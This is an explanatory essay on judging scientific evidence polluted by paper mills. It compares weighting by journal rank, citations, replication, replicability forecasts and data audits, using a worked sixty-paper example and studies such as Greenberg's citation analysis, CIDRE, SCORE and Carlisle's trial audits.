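Suppose a paper's weight is the share of its journal's papers that remain unretracted, and a mill gets its forty supplement papers into a journal with 1,000 sound ones. Every mill paper has full weight until the retractions begin. If publishers eventually retract one in four of the mill papers, as Richardson expects for mill papers in general, 1,030 of the journal's 1,040 papers remain, and the thirty remaining mill papers still have a weight of 0.99 each.

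Penalties also tend to fall on the owner of the reputation. Wiley lost $18 million in revenue in one quarter and, according to Medical Brief, expected to lose $35 million to $40 million over the year. A broker loses much less when an index drops a journal, because it can offer its customers another journal, as ARDA did. Giving recent papers more weight in a journal's record would penalize a compromised journal sooner, but would also let it recover sooner.

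### The sixty papers by journal

Highly ranked journals published 10 of the mill's 40 supplement papers (25%), 4 of the 12 honest trials (33%), and 2 of the 8 survey analyses (25%).

| How the reader uses journal rank | Positive share |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 85% (51 of 60) |
| Counts papers in highly ranked journals twice | 84% (64 of 76) |
| Counts only highly ranked journals | 81% (13 of 16) |
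| The same, if the mill had placed only 2 papers there | 63% (5 of 8) |
| The same, if the mill had placed none there | 50% (3 of 6) |

Restricting the count to highly ranked journals discards 44 papers but changes the estimate by only four points. These journals published 30% of the honest papers and 25% of the mill's, so a high rank is very weak evidence that a paper is honest. Even if they had published none of the mill's papers, support would be 50%, because two of the survey analyses would remain in the count.

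The result also depends on which journals publish the null trials. If highly ranked journals preferred striking findings and had published one null trial instead of three, support among their papers would be 93%, higher than the figure the reader would get by ignoring rank.

### Newcomers, poorer countries and unfashionable topics

Weighting by record penalises people who haven't had a chance to build one. A new research group may have good data and no reputation. A hospital in a poor country may publish in a local journal, perhaps in a language that few foreign researchers read. Impact factors depend on citations, so a sound study of a neglected disease will tend to appear in a journal with a low one. Some journals have no impact factor. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* found one for only 77% of the venues in its survey. Low weight can also perpetuate itself,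 because papers that readers ignore don't get cited.

The usual reply is that a track record is still information. If 5% of one journal's papers are fabricated and 20% of another's, a reader who trusts both journals equally will make avoidable mistakes. Fairness to authors can't settle how much to trust their paper, because an estimate of whether a supplement works isn't a reward for them. This is a good argument when the reader knows nothing else about a paper, but it weakens quickly once someone examines it. If an auditor asks for the raw data, and 90% of genuine studies but only 10% of fabricated ones pass the check, then about 0.6% of the first journal's passing papers are fabricated, compared with 2.7% of the second's.

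| | Chance the paper is genuine, from the journal alone | Chance after it passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Journal with 5% fabricated papers | 95% | 99.4% |
| Journal with 20% fabricated papers | 80% | 97.3% |

A gap of 15 points shrinks to two. In the finance study, too, the journal's apparent effect on robustness nearly vanished once the paper's other features were known. It is therefore defensible to use a journal's or author's record as a starting weight that direct evidence can override, but much less defensible to use it to decide which papers to examine.

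New journals still need some starting weight. One option is to treat every journal as if it began with 20 papers, one of them fabricated. A new journal's estimated fabrication rate then starts at 5% and falls to 3.3% after ten sound papers and 0.1% after a thousand. This rule doesn't shut out honest newcomers, but a paper mill whose journal has a bad record can close it, open another and start again at 5%. Raising the starting estimate would deter the mill, but it would also give every honest new journal less weight.

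## Weighting by citations and detecting anomalies in the citation network

The citations a paper receives are a more specific measure than its journal's impact factor, and they come from people who have presumably read the paper. A reader could therefore give more weight to frequently cited papers. Citation links could also be a warning sign, since paper mills often have their papers cite one another to make them look established.

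### How citations turned a weak claim into a fact

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the belief that, in the muscle disease inclusion body myositis, patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, which then injures the fibres. He collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations among them.

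Four papers with experimental data supported the claim, and six had data that weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this evidence, so weighting the papers by citations instead of counting them equally raises estimated support from 40% to 94%.

The neglected papers were not obviously worse than the supportive ones. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The laboratory behind the supportive papers also wrote two of the critical papers, one of which it never cited again.

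Greenberg calls this citation bias. He distinguishes it from amplification, in which papers that contain no data on a claim spread it further. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold, while supportive citation paths (chains of citations linking one paper to another) increased 777-fold. The number of possible paths grows very quickly in any expanding network, so the second increase is less dramatic than it sounds. It is more informative that 95% of all the paths ran through four review articles by a single research group.

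Some authors also changed the meaning of what they cited. Three papers cited one study as confirming the claim, though it had found no β-amyloid or related protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. In another case, papers that cited a hypothesis presented it as fact.

A more sophisticated score than a raw citation count would not have helped. Greenberg ranked the papers with a method by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, which is similar to PageRank and ranks papers higher when other well-connected papers cite them. The ten highest-ranked papers all supported the claim, and six of them contained no data on whether it held in patients. He then simulated a network in which authors who made the claim also cited comparable critical work. Five of the six critical papers rose to the top group, so selective citation was enough to produce the original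 ranking.

This study covers one claim, chosen by the person who criticised it, and did not test whether the claim is true. But everyone involved seems to have been a real researcher with real data, so citation weights can fail this badly even without fabricated papers.

### Do citations predict replication?

Even if cases like this are rare, citations might be a poor guide on average. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers whose experiments other teams had repeated. The papers came from psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Half failed to replicate, and by the end of 2019 these had on average 153 more citations than those that did replicate, or about 16 more per year. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers relax their standards when a result is interesting, though their data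 can't show this.

A blog post about the study, also called *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), argues that papers should not be labelled replicable or nonreplicable based on the result of a replication study. A single replication can fail or succeed by luck. The study also used a graded measure, the size of the replicated effect relative to the original. A full-sized effect was associated with 85 fewer citations than no effect, but this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.057). The citation gap was largest among the *Nature* and *Science* papers, but there were only 21 of these, so a few famous papers could strongly affect the average.

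Other data suggest a weaker relationship or none. Citation counts, like impact factors, were weak and inconsistent predictors of research quality in Dougherty and Horne's data. *Revised* (2019), a blog analysis of 99 studies, found no association between replication and later citations, though it describes its own method as "pretty dirty". In systems biology, the relationship is reversed. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that reproducible models published from 2013 to 2020 received an average of 3.4 extra citations. Citations probably measure how interesting a paper is, which is a poor guide to whether its result will hold up. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* uses citations as a measure of interest in its simulations.

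Weighting by citations would matter less if researchers stopped citing results that had failed to replicate. Only 12% of the later citations that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked acknowledged the failure, and they found no significant change in the citation gap. In a sample of 228 psychology papers, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) found that a published failure was associated with an average 14% decline in citations, which would still leave a refuted paper with most of its weight. The two results are compatible, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy estimated that the gap narrowed by 1.2 citations per year, with a standard error of 0.9. In economics, *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) found that critical comments in a leading journal had no effect on citations to the original papers, even when the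 comments diagnosed substantive problems.

### Labelling citations as supporting or contrasting

Hostile citations distort a raw count just as they distort trust flow. One remedy is to record the purpose of each citation. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* (2010) provides a machine-readable vocabulary for this. Commercial services such as scite instead use software to label each citation as supporting, contrasting or just mentioning the cited work, based on the sentence around it.

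As with screens for fabricated papers, overall accuracy is misleading here because critical citations are rare. In Greenberg's network, 21 of the 675 citations were critical. Software that caught 80% of those and wrongly labelled 5% of the rest as contrasting would find 17 critical citations and raise 33 false alarms. Two-thirds of its "contrasting" labels would be wrong, even though it had correctly judged whether a citation was critical about 95% of the time.

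Perfect labels would not have solved the problem either, because the bias lay in the citations that authors never made. They would have shown 636 supporting citations and 21 critical ones, or 97% support. Labels also depend on whether citing authors describe the cited work correctly. *MyCites* reports a check of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the statement at all, and another 11.1% were open to a different reading. A labeller that looked only at the citing sentence would accept the claims of the three papers that cited a largely negative study as confirmation.

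### Citations for sale

Anyone who weights papers by citations also has to consider that people sell citations. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) invented a researcher at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 papers for him about fake news. The papers cited only one another. After the team uploaded them to preprint servers, Google Scholar credited the invented researcher with 380 citations and listed him as the 36th most cited researcher on the topic. Some of the citations were to papers that nobody had written, which Google Scholar indexed anyway. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) had already manipulated Google Scholar's citation counts with false papers in *The Google Scholar Experiment*.

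The team then contacted a company that advertised a citation-boosting service and bought 50 citations for the invented researcher. The citations appeared in five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. Two of the five papers mentioned none of the works in their reference lists in the text, and the other three left out 69% to 90% of them. Readers can easily check for this, but they need the full text, not just the citation count. Deleting a citing paper doesn't necessarily remove its citations from the count, because Google Scholar continued to count citations from papers that one of the servers had removed.

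Ibrahim and colleagues propose a citation concentration index to find such cases. A researcher has an index of 20 if 20 papers each cite them at least 20 times. Leading scientists can also score highly, so the team multiplies the index by the share of the researcher's citations that come from papers citing them this heavily. No Nobel laureate scored above 2 on the adjusted index, while four scientists known from public scandals all scored above 5. Fewer than 500 researchers overall scored above 5. Four known cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

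*Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers* similarly looks for authors whose citations are unusually concentrated. For the author with the most uneven pattern, it found 73 papers by others that each cited his work 17 or more times, 72 of them in the same journal. Reviewers or editors who pressure authors into citing them can also produce such patterns, so purchased citations are only one possible explanation.

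References can also be hidden from readers. Publishers file each article's reference list with a registry such as Crossref, and many databases count citations from these files rather than from the article itself. If a filed list includes extra papers, those papers gain citations that appear nowhere in the article. Comparing the filed list with the printed one would reveal the additions, but this requires access to both.

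Even legitimate records can distort citation counts based on open citation data. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, found that downloads of biodiversity data come with their own reference lists. If the references in these lists were counted as ordinary citations, they would make up 99.8% of the citations used to calculate the 2020 impact factor of the taxonomy journal *Zootaxa*.

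### Comparing journals with a null model

Citation stacking is the practice of raising a journal's impact factor with concentrated citations from a partner journal. Clarivate, which publishes impact factors, suspends suspected journals from its annual ranking but doesn't disclose exactly how it identifies them. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2020) introduced CIDRE, an open alternative designed to detect groups of journals that cite one another more than their size and subject would explain.

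CIDRE needs a null model, an estimate of how many citations one journal would give another if nothing unusual were happening. It first sorts journals into blocks that roughly correspond to research fields. The expected number of citations from journal A to journal B is then

expected citations = (citations A gives) × (citations B receives) × (citations from A's block to B's block) / (all citations A's block gives × all citations B's block receives)

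Suppose both journals belong to a field whose journals together give 100,000 citations a year and receive 100,000, with 80,000 of the citations they give staying within the field. If A gives 1,000 citations a year and B receives 500, the formula predicts four citations from A to B. Forty would be far too many to attribute to chance.

The algorithm then proceeds in four steps:

1. It keeps a link from A to B only if the number of citations is significantly higher than expected and more than half of A's citations to B are to papers from the previous two years, the period that counts towards the impact factor.
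2. It gives each journal a donor score, the share of its outgoing citations that are excessive, and a recipient score, the same share for incoming citations.
3. It removes every journal whose scores are both below 15% and recalculates the scores for the rest, counting only citations from journals that remain, until it has nothing left to remove.
4. It reports each connected group that still has at least 50 citations between its members.

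Kojaku and colleagues applied CIDRE to 48,821 journals and found 184 groups between 2010 and 2019. CIDRE detected 12 of the 22 groups in which Clarivate had suspended journals, ten of them before Clarivate reported them. Standard methods for finding communities detected none. CIDRE missed at least one group because the offending papers had been retracted and were missing from the database. When the team added them back, CIDRE found the group.

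CIDRE also flagged 159 groups that Clarivate had never suspended. Over half resulted from a single paper or author giving many of the citations. Some have innocent explanations. The 2015 edition of a literature journal's annual bibliography supplied all the excess citations in that journal's group. Two crystallography journals told authors to cite the paper describing a popular piece of software. A case in surgery is harder to judge. Two journals required authors to cite a reporting guideline published in a third, and the guideline's author helped run the third journal and one of the other two. The team warns against using CIDRE for automated decisions or in place of expert judgment.

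### Error rates in a newer test

Mohasel Arjomandi tested CIDRE on open citation data against later suspensions. CIDRE found none of the 15 pairs of journals that Clarivate had named between 2018 and 2023. Some publishers don't file their reference lists, so part of the evidence was missing. But CIDRE also missed two pairs with good data, which suggests a flaw in the third step.

In one of these pairs, 83% of the citations to the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* were excessive citations from a much larger journal, *Optik*. These were under 6% of the citations *Optik* gave, so CIDRE removed *Optik*. The smaller journal's score then fell to zero, and CIDRE removed it too. Lowering the threshold for donors did not help, because at 1% the largest group grew to 3,056 journals, too many to identify a pair.

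A modified version examines only the journal receiving the citations. Over nine years, it flagged 10 of the 28 journals (36%) that Clarivate had listed for stacking, compared with 3.4% of all 29,611 journals tested. Even compared with journals of similar size, the listed journals were flagged about five times as often. But the method missed the other 18, and it flagged about 1,000 journals in total, so only about 1% of the flagged journals were on Clarivate's stacking list.

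Some of the others may be cases that Clarivate missed. In a sample of flagged pairs, 28% had at least one other warning sign, compared with 6% of matched pairs. The most common sign was a shared publisher, which is weak evidence because publishers often own several journals on neighbouring subjects. The method also flagged one of six journals that Clarivate newly listed for 2024 and 2025, but six journals are too few to draw conclusions from. A much simpler rule flags a journal if it gets at least 50 citations, and at least 15% of its total, from one other journal. This rule found 7 of the 28 and raised slightly fewer flags overall.

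### The sixty papers as a citation network

The mill behind the supplement papers would benefit from a positive citation weight. Suppose each of the 30 papers in its cluster receives ten citations from the others, plus the three from honest papers. Suppose also that each honest paper receives three citations, except the two null papers, which receive none. Weighting by citations would then raise support from the original 85% to 94%.

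Treating dense mutual citation as a warning sign seems more promising, since those 30 papers cite each other heavily. But it would also flag the four null papers, which come from two groups that mainly cite each other.

| How the reader uses citations | Positive share |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 85% (51 of 60) |
| Weights each paper by citations received | 94% |
| Removes dense clusters, including the four null papers | 81% (21 of 26) |
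| Removes the mill's cluster but keeps the four null papers | 70% (21 of 30) |
| Removes dense clusters after the mill has spread its citations | 91% (51 of 56) |

The detector removes 30 of the 40 fabricated papers, but it also wrongly removes four genuine ones. Those four are nearly half of all the null evidence, so losing them cancels most of the benefit, and support falls by only four points.

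Honest specialists form dense clusters because they have few other relevant papers to cite. If only two groups have tested the supplement at a particular dose, each has to cite the other. CIDRE is even more likely to flag a young field. All the field's papers are recent, so its citations easily meet the condition that more than half go to the previous two years. CIDRE also sorts journals into blocks using twenty years of citations combined, and a new specialty may be too small to get its own block. The null model would then overestimate how much the specialty's journals cite the wider field.

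Dense citation among specialists isn't always healthy, either. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes studies of surgery to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. Its network analysis found a "frenzy of mutual citation amongst authors with shared beliefs", while an article questioning the operation's effectiveness received only two citations. This pattern is a reason to discount the agreement somewhat, but not evidence that the operations were never performed. Counting such a cluster as a few dependent studies would be better than deleting it.

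Paper mills can also adapt once they know how detection works. In the example above, the 30 clustered papers need 300 citations. A mill that sells papers on many subjects could place one citation in each of 300 other papers, among dozens of other references. No two papers would cite each other, and no author would have an unusual concentration of citations from one source. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the network's shape can never prove that somebody bought a citation, because the payment happens outside the network.

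Spreading citations this way may leave a different trace, because the citing papers are less related to the papers they cite. Mohasel Arjomandi found that titles were less similar in flagged pairs of journals than in matched pairs. But a mill that produces hundreds of papers on heart disease could plausibly cite a blood-pressure trial in many of them. The two null groups can't avoid detection this way, because they cite the work relevant to their own. If the mill spreads its citations and the reader keeps using the same detector, the detector removes only the null groups' four papers, and support rises to 91%.

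## Weighting by replication

A paper mill and its customers can supply or buy a paper's author list, journal placement and citations, but they can't control an outside laboratory that repeats the experiment. A direct replication uses the same method to collect new data, so a polished original paper doesn't improve the new result. If a mill invents a trial of a useless supplement, an honest team that repeats it with a single test planned in advance has about a 2.5% chance of finding a significant benefit.

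The drawback of replication is that checking a paper takes more work than fabricating one. A mill can make up a trial at a desk, but whoever doubts it has to recruit patients. This is the reverse of Douceur's puzzles, where the newcomer does the hard work and the checker needs one calculation. Genuine papers are hard to retest too. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50 of them. The data needed to calculate effect sizes and plan sample sizes were publicly available for four of the 193.

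### What the large programmes found

Psychology's replication problems drew wide attention after 2015, according to Dolan (2026) in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*. That year, the Open Science Collaboration published the results of its project to retest psychology findings. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, the main report on the cancer experiments by Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), says that psychologists had run 307 systematic replications by 2021, of which 64% gave a significant result in the original direction, with effects 68% as large as the original ones.

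The cancer results were worse. Of 97 positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers, 43% were significant in the same direction when retested. The retests were large enough that about 87% should have been significant if the original estimates were accurate. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original papers.

In Brazil, a network of laboratories repeated biomedical experiments that used one of three common methods: a cell survival test, a measure of gene activity, or a maze for studying anxiety in rodents. According to the interview in *Reproducibility*, the first version of the team's preprint, posted in April 2025, reported replication rates between 15% and 45%, depending on which of five criteria the team applied.

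The largest recent programme is SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports its retests of 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. Reviewers checked each plan in advance, and the typical retest had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The retests gave a significant result in the original direction for 55% of claims but 49% of papers. The right figure is 49% if the claims in a paper are either all true or all false, and 55% if they are independent, which is the effective-number problem again. In about a tenth of papers, the new result was significant in the opposite direction.

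None of these rates measures how much of a literature is false. SCORE retested only positive results, and a result that was published because it was large tends to shrink when retested, even if the effect is real. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) combined each SCORE original with its retest, using methods that correct for this kind of bias. The combined evidence pointed to some effect in 59% to 81% of pairs, depending on the method. The estimated effect sizes were much closer to those in the retests than to those in the originals.

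### One retest, several verdicts

Replication means repeating a method and getting the same results, but as Nosek and Errington (2017) point out in *Making sense of replications*, someone has to decide what counts as the same. In SCORE, the median original study had 206 participants and found a correlation of 0.25, while the median retest had 545 and found 0.10. If these figures came from a single claim, the 95% confidence intervals would be 0.12 to 0.37 for the original and 0.02 to 0.18 for the retest, using a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) on the Fisher-transformed scale.

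| Criterion for success | Verdict on this case | SCORE papers that succeeded | Positive cancer effects that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Success | Not used | 79% |
| Original and retest together are significant | Success (combined correlation 0.14) | 75% | 62% |
| Retest is within the range predicted from the original, allowing for error in both | Success, barely (0.09 to 0.39) | 51% | 58% |
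| Retest is significant in the same direction | Success (p = 0.02) | 49% | 43% |
| Retest is within the original's confidence interval | Failure | 39% | 43% |
| Original is within the retest's confidence interval | Failure | 29% | 18% |

The effect kept its sign but shrank by more than half, so whether the retest succeeded depends on which of those a reader cares about. With 206 participants instead of 545, the same correlation of 0.10 would have had a p-value of 0.15, and the retest would also have failed the most popular criterion. López-Nicolás found that at typical sample sizes, none of SCORE's methods could reliably determine whether a single retest had succeeded.

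Significance in the same direction is a reasonable test of whether a claim like "the supplement lowers blood pressure" has replicated. Confidence intervals matter more when the claim is "it lowers blood pressure by 8 points", which is what a doctor would want to know. Whoever builds a weighting scheme has to choose the test before seeing the results, since that choice alone can move SCORE's success rate from 29% to 75%.

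Null results are easier to confirm than positive ones, because a retest only has to find nothing significant, which a small or sloppy experiment does readily. In the cancer project, 80% of null effects succeeded on at least three of five criteria, compared with 40% of positive effects. That comparison included only 15 null effects, but the asymmetry follows from counting a nonsignificant retest as confirmation.

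### How few claims anyone retests

SCORE began with claims from 3,900 papers and selected 1,500 as eligible for replication. Teams started work on 198 and finished 164, or 4% of the original sample. The wider programme, which also covered reanalysis and forecasting, involved 865 researchers and ran from 2019 to 2026.

Outside such programmes, coverage is harder to estimate. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* puts the world's output at more than 10 million publications in 2024. A thousand programmes the size of SCORE would retest less than 2% of that year's publications. Individual researchers also run replications, which made up 2.5% of the computing-education papers that Garcia and colleagues searched. If each retested a different paper, about one paper in forty would have been checked, and the share is probably lower in most fields. Errington,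 Iorns and colleagues (2014) say in *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* that people widely assume later work has reproduced the findings it builds on, but that researchers rarely perform or publish direct replications.

Roughly 97% of papers have no retests, so the result of a scheme that weights papers by their retests will mostly reflect the weight it gives to papers without any.

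### Two retests of the supplement

The sixty-paper example has only two retests, one of a null trial and one of a positive trial. Neither found an effect, which points to the truth, but using them to adjust the count of papers achieves little:

| How the reader uses the retests | Positive share |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 85% (51 of 60) |
| Drops the failed positive trial and counts the confirmed null trial twice | 83% (50 of 60) |
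| Drops the failed trial, and weights untested papers by the cancer project's success rates (40% if positive, 80% if null) | 73% |
| Counts only the retests' own results | 0% (0 of 2) |

The confirmed null trial would have to count as much as 142 papers to bring the estimate down to the 25% found among the honest trials. The third rule is biased against every positive claim, true or false. It appears to improve the estimate here, but it would lower the estimate just as much for a supplement that works.

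Counting only the retests gives the best answer here, but the evidence is very thin. Neither of the two retests found an effect, so the 95% confidence interval for how often such retests would find one runs from 0% to 84%. If the true rate were 84%, both retests would find nothing about one time in forty. The upper limit is just below the 85% that the reader got from counting papers.

A probability makes better use of the two results, because both concern the same claim. How far they move it depends on the quality of the retests. Starting from even odds:

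| Assumption about the two retests | Odds against the supplement | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Large and planned in advance (95% chance of detecting a real effect, 2.5% false positives) | 380 to 1 | 0.3% |
| No better than the honest trials (80% and 25%) | 14 to 1 | 7% |
| The same, but with a shared flaw, so that they count as one | 3.75 to 1 | 21% |
| Too small (30% and 2.5%) | 1.9 to 1 | 34% |

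A retest's sample size and plan matter more than its verdict, because a reader who knows only that two retests "failed" can't tell these rows apart.

### Forecasting a retest instead of running one

Because few findings are retested, researchers have tried to predict how retests would turn out. SCORE was originally meant to do this. The New York Times (2026) traces the programme to Adam Russell, a DARPA manager who imagined something like a credit score for scientific findings.

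People are fairly good at predicting whether a claim will replicate. SCORE tried two methods. In one, small groups held a structured discussion of each claim and then gave probabilities. In the other, participants in a prediction market traded contracts whose prices served as forecasts. Guessing would be right about half the time. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the groups were right 76% of the time and the markets 78%, each by its most favourable measure.

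Earlier statistical models seemed to predict replication about as well as prediction markets. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained a model on data from four replication projects and correctly predicted 70% of the outcomes in held-out studies. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports much worse results for SCORE's three automated systems, which were built on quite different principles. They roughly reproduced the spread of experts' judgments but couldn't distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

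The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition. Teams used automated methods to give each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers scored them with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The table combines the second round's results with those in the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*.

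| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of the top-rated fifth minus the bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points (78% against 33%) |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points (61% against 29%) |

The organisers had said that automated prediction would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a real solution to the large volume of papers. The jump in the second round came after teams could train on the first round's outcomes, and both rounds drew on SCORE. The third round used a different project, on health behaviour, and the forecasts became overconfident. This suggests that the models had partly learned patterns specific to one dataset, although 41 claims is a small sample. The comparison also overstates every team's performance, because it uses each team's best set of predictions, chosen after the outcomes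 were known.

Even so, claims in the top fifth in the third round had about 1.8 times the average claim's odds of replicating. This is useful when nothing else is known about a paper.

Language models offer other substitutes. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) uses them as simulated participants (a "silicon sample") to test whether the published effect appears. This might suit a study of how people respond to a question's wording, but not one that measures their blood pressure. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people trade alongside software agents trained on past replications. With a few exceptions, the mixed markets did at least as well as agents alone.

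Models can also rerun an analysis on the original data. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) reports that models did this for 180 studies and reached the original conclusion in 96% of cases, compared with 74% for human reanalysts. However, the models recovered the original effect size only 41% of the time and may have confirmed the claims too readily, which is a little worrying for a literature that contains fabricated papers. In any case, rerunning the analysis on a competently fabricated dataset will always give the published result.

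A common criticism of text-based predictors is that they learn style, and it has some merit. Brian Uzzi, who trained a neural network on papers that others had retested, told Kellogg Insight that a paper's numbers were "basically uncorrelated with replication", while its wording was informative (*How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the "Replication Crisis"*). *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*, by Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, found in 299 replications that language predicted the outcome even after controlling for the study's design, results and authors.

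Style may well be a fair clue among honest papers, if careful researchers write differently from careless ones, but it becomes a bad one once somebody can profit from imitating it. A paper mill could have a language model write forty reports in the style of studies that replicate, at no extra cost. These predictors were also trained mostly on studies that took place, so their training data included few fabricated trials. The result of an actual retest doesn't depend on the paper's wording.

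### How retests mislead

Researchers mostly retest papers that have attracted attention. The cancer project chose high-impact papers, and individual teams tend to pick famous or doubted results. SCORE sampled papers at random, but feasibility affected which retests were completed, and psychology supplied 24% of the sampled papers and 35% of the completed retests. Paper-mill papers about an obscure gene are not famous, and few researchers would bother to question them, so they will usually keep whatever weight a scheme gives to untested work.

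Some events can't be repeated, such as an election or the floods that carved Bretz's landscape. SCORE partly addressed this problem by testing 66 of its papers on existing data that the original authors hadn't used, and these succeeded about as often as papers retested with new data (51% against 48%). But a different dataset can contain the same error. If someone repeated the supplement's eight survey analyses on another survey, people who take the supplement would probably exercise more there too, and the false result would replicate.

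A failed retest may also reflect changed conditions. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each is arguably a different study. Researchers whose findings fail to replicate often point to differences like this, sometimes rightly. The cancer project offers some evidence against accepting this explanation in general, since neither the sharing of original materials nor the quality of the original authors' advice was consistently linked to success.

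Retests by the original authors or people close to them deserve less weight than a simple count would give them, since authors who repeat their own work rarely report contradictory results. Counting a retest as part of the original group's vote whenever the two share authors would handle the obvious cases, but it would miss retests by a former student or by a laboratory that depends on the original group for its materials.

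Fabricated retests are the more serious problem if reviewers start giving replications extra weight. A mill that can fabricate a trial can also fabricate a replication of it and sell that to an unconnected team. Real retests are so scarce that very few forgeries would be needed to distort the result. The supplement has only two retests, both null, so three fabricated positive ones would raise support from 0% to 60% for a reader who counted only retests.

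The large programmes have protections against this that an ordinary paper calling itself a replication lacks. In SCORE and the cancer project, reviewers approved the plan before the work began, and the teams committed to reporting whatever they found. A scheme could reserve the extra weight for retests of that kind, but it would then have even fewer retests to draw on, and it would rely on the programmes' organisers much as a network defence relies on its seeds.

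## Audits of data and where they came from

Repeating a study requires new patients, while checking the original data may take only a few hours. Such a check relies on data provenance, the checkable record of where a study's data came from and how the researchers handled them. Most published papers include very little of this record beyond some averages in a table.

### What patient records reveal

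John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For some of them he obtained individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each participant. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020), he counted copied data, impossible values and incorrect calculations as false data, even if they were honest mistakes. He called a trial a "zombie" if the false data were bad enough that he would expect a retraction.

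| | Trials | With false data | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records examined | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| No patient records | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

A typical spreadsheet had about 4,600 values, while a typical paper describes the patients at the start of a trial with about ten numbers. Carlisle could rarely tell whether a single value was true, but he could find patterns by colouring cells by value, looking for repeated sequences and checking final digits. In one trial of 536 patients, he saw copied blocks only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. By then, he had edited the paper through five revisions and the journal had published it. In another case, the authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

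The comparison exaggerates what patient records add, because Carlisle didn't request them at random. Until early 2019 he asked for them only when something looked suspicious. The journal then began requesting records with every trial from seven countries that submitted many manuscripts, including China, India and Egypt. Over 40% of the spreadsheets received from then on still contained false data, so suspicion alone doesn't explain the high rate. After the change, Carlisle also received records for 29 trials from other countries, 12 of which had false data. Only one of the 29 was a zombie, compared with 34 of the 108 trials from the seven countries. False data therefore seem to be common everywhere, but the 26% zombie rate shouldn't be applied to trials in general.

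Carlisle also made these judgments alone, knowing who had written each paper. He says the most important problem with his study is that it "records my opinion". He sometimes found false data only on a second or third look, so he probably missed some.

Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of these submissions and found little in the manuscripts that could have identified the worst trials. All 35 trials that warranted retraction had patient records available. They came from single centres and had somewhat fewer authors, but these features weren't enough to identify them reliably. A standard tool for assessing bias looks at how well a trial was designed, and a fabricated trial can have an excellent design. The tool rated 34% of the 35 trials as high risk, compared with 44% of the trials with milder problems.

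### Checks on the published numbers

Some checks don't need patient records. The GRIM test, which Nicholas Brown and James Heathers described in 2017, checks whether whole-number answers could produce a reported mean. Suppose a trial asks 37 patients on how many days last week they took the supplement, and reports a mean of 5.45. The total number of days must be a whole number. A total of 201 gives a mean of 5.43 and a total of 202 gives 5.46, so no set of answers gives 5.45.

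For n participants and a mean reported to d decimal places, the chance that an invented mean fails the test is roughly

1 − n / 10^d

A random mean reported to two decimals has a 63% chance of failing the test with 37 participants, a 10% chance with 90, and no chance with 100 or more. If a trial reports blood pressure to one decimal place, the test works only with fewer than ten patients. A failure may also be due to a typing error or to some patients skipping the question.

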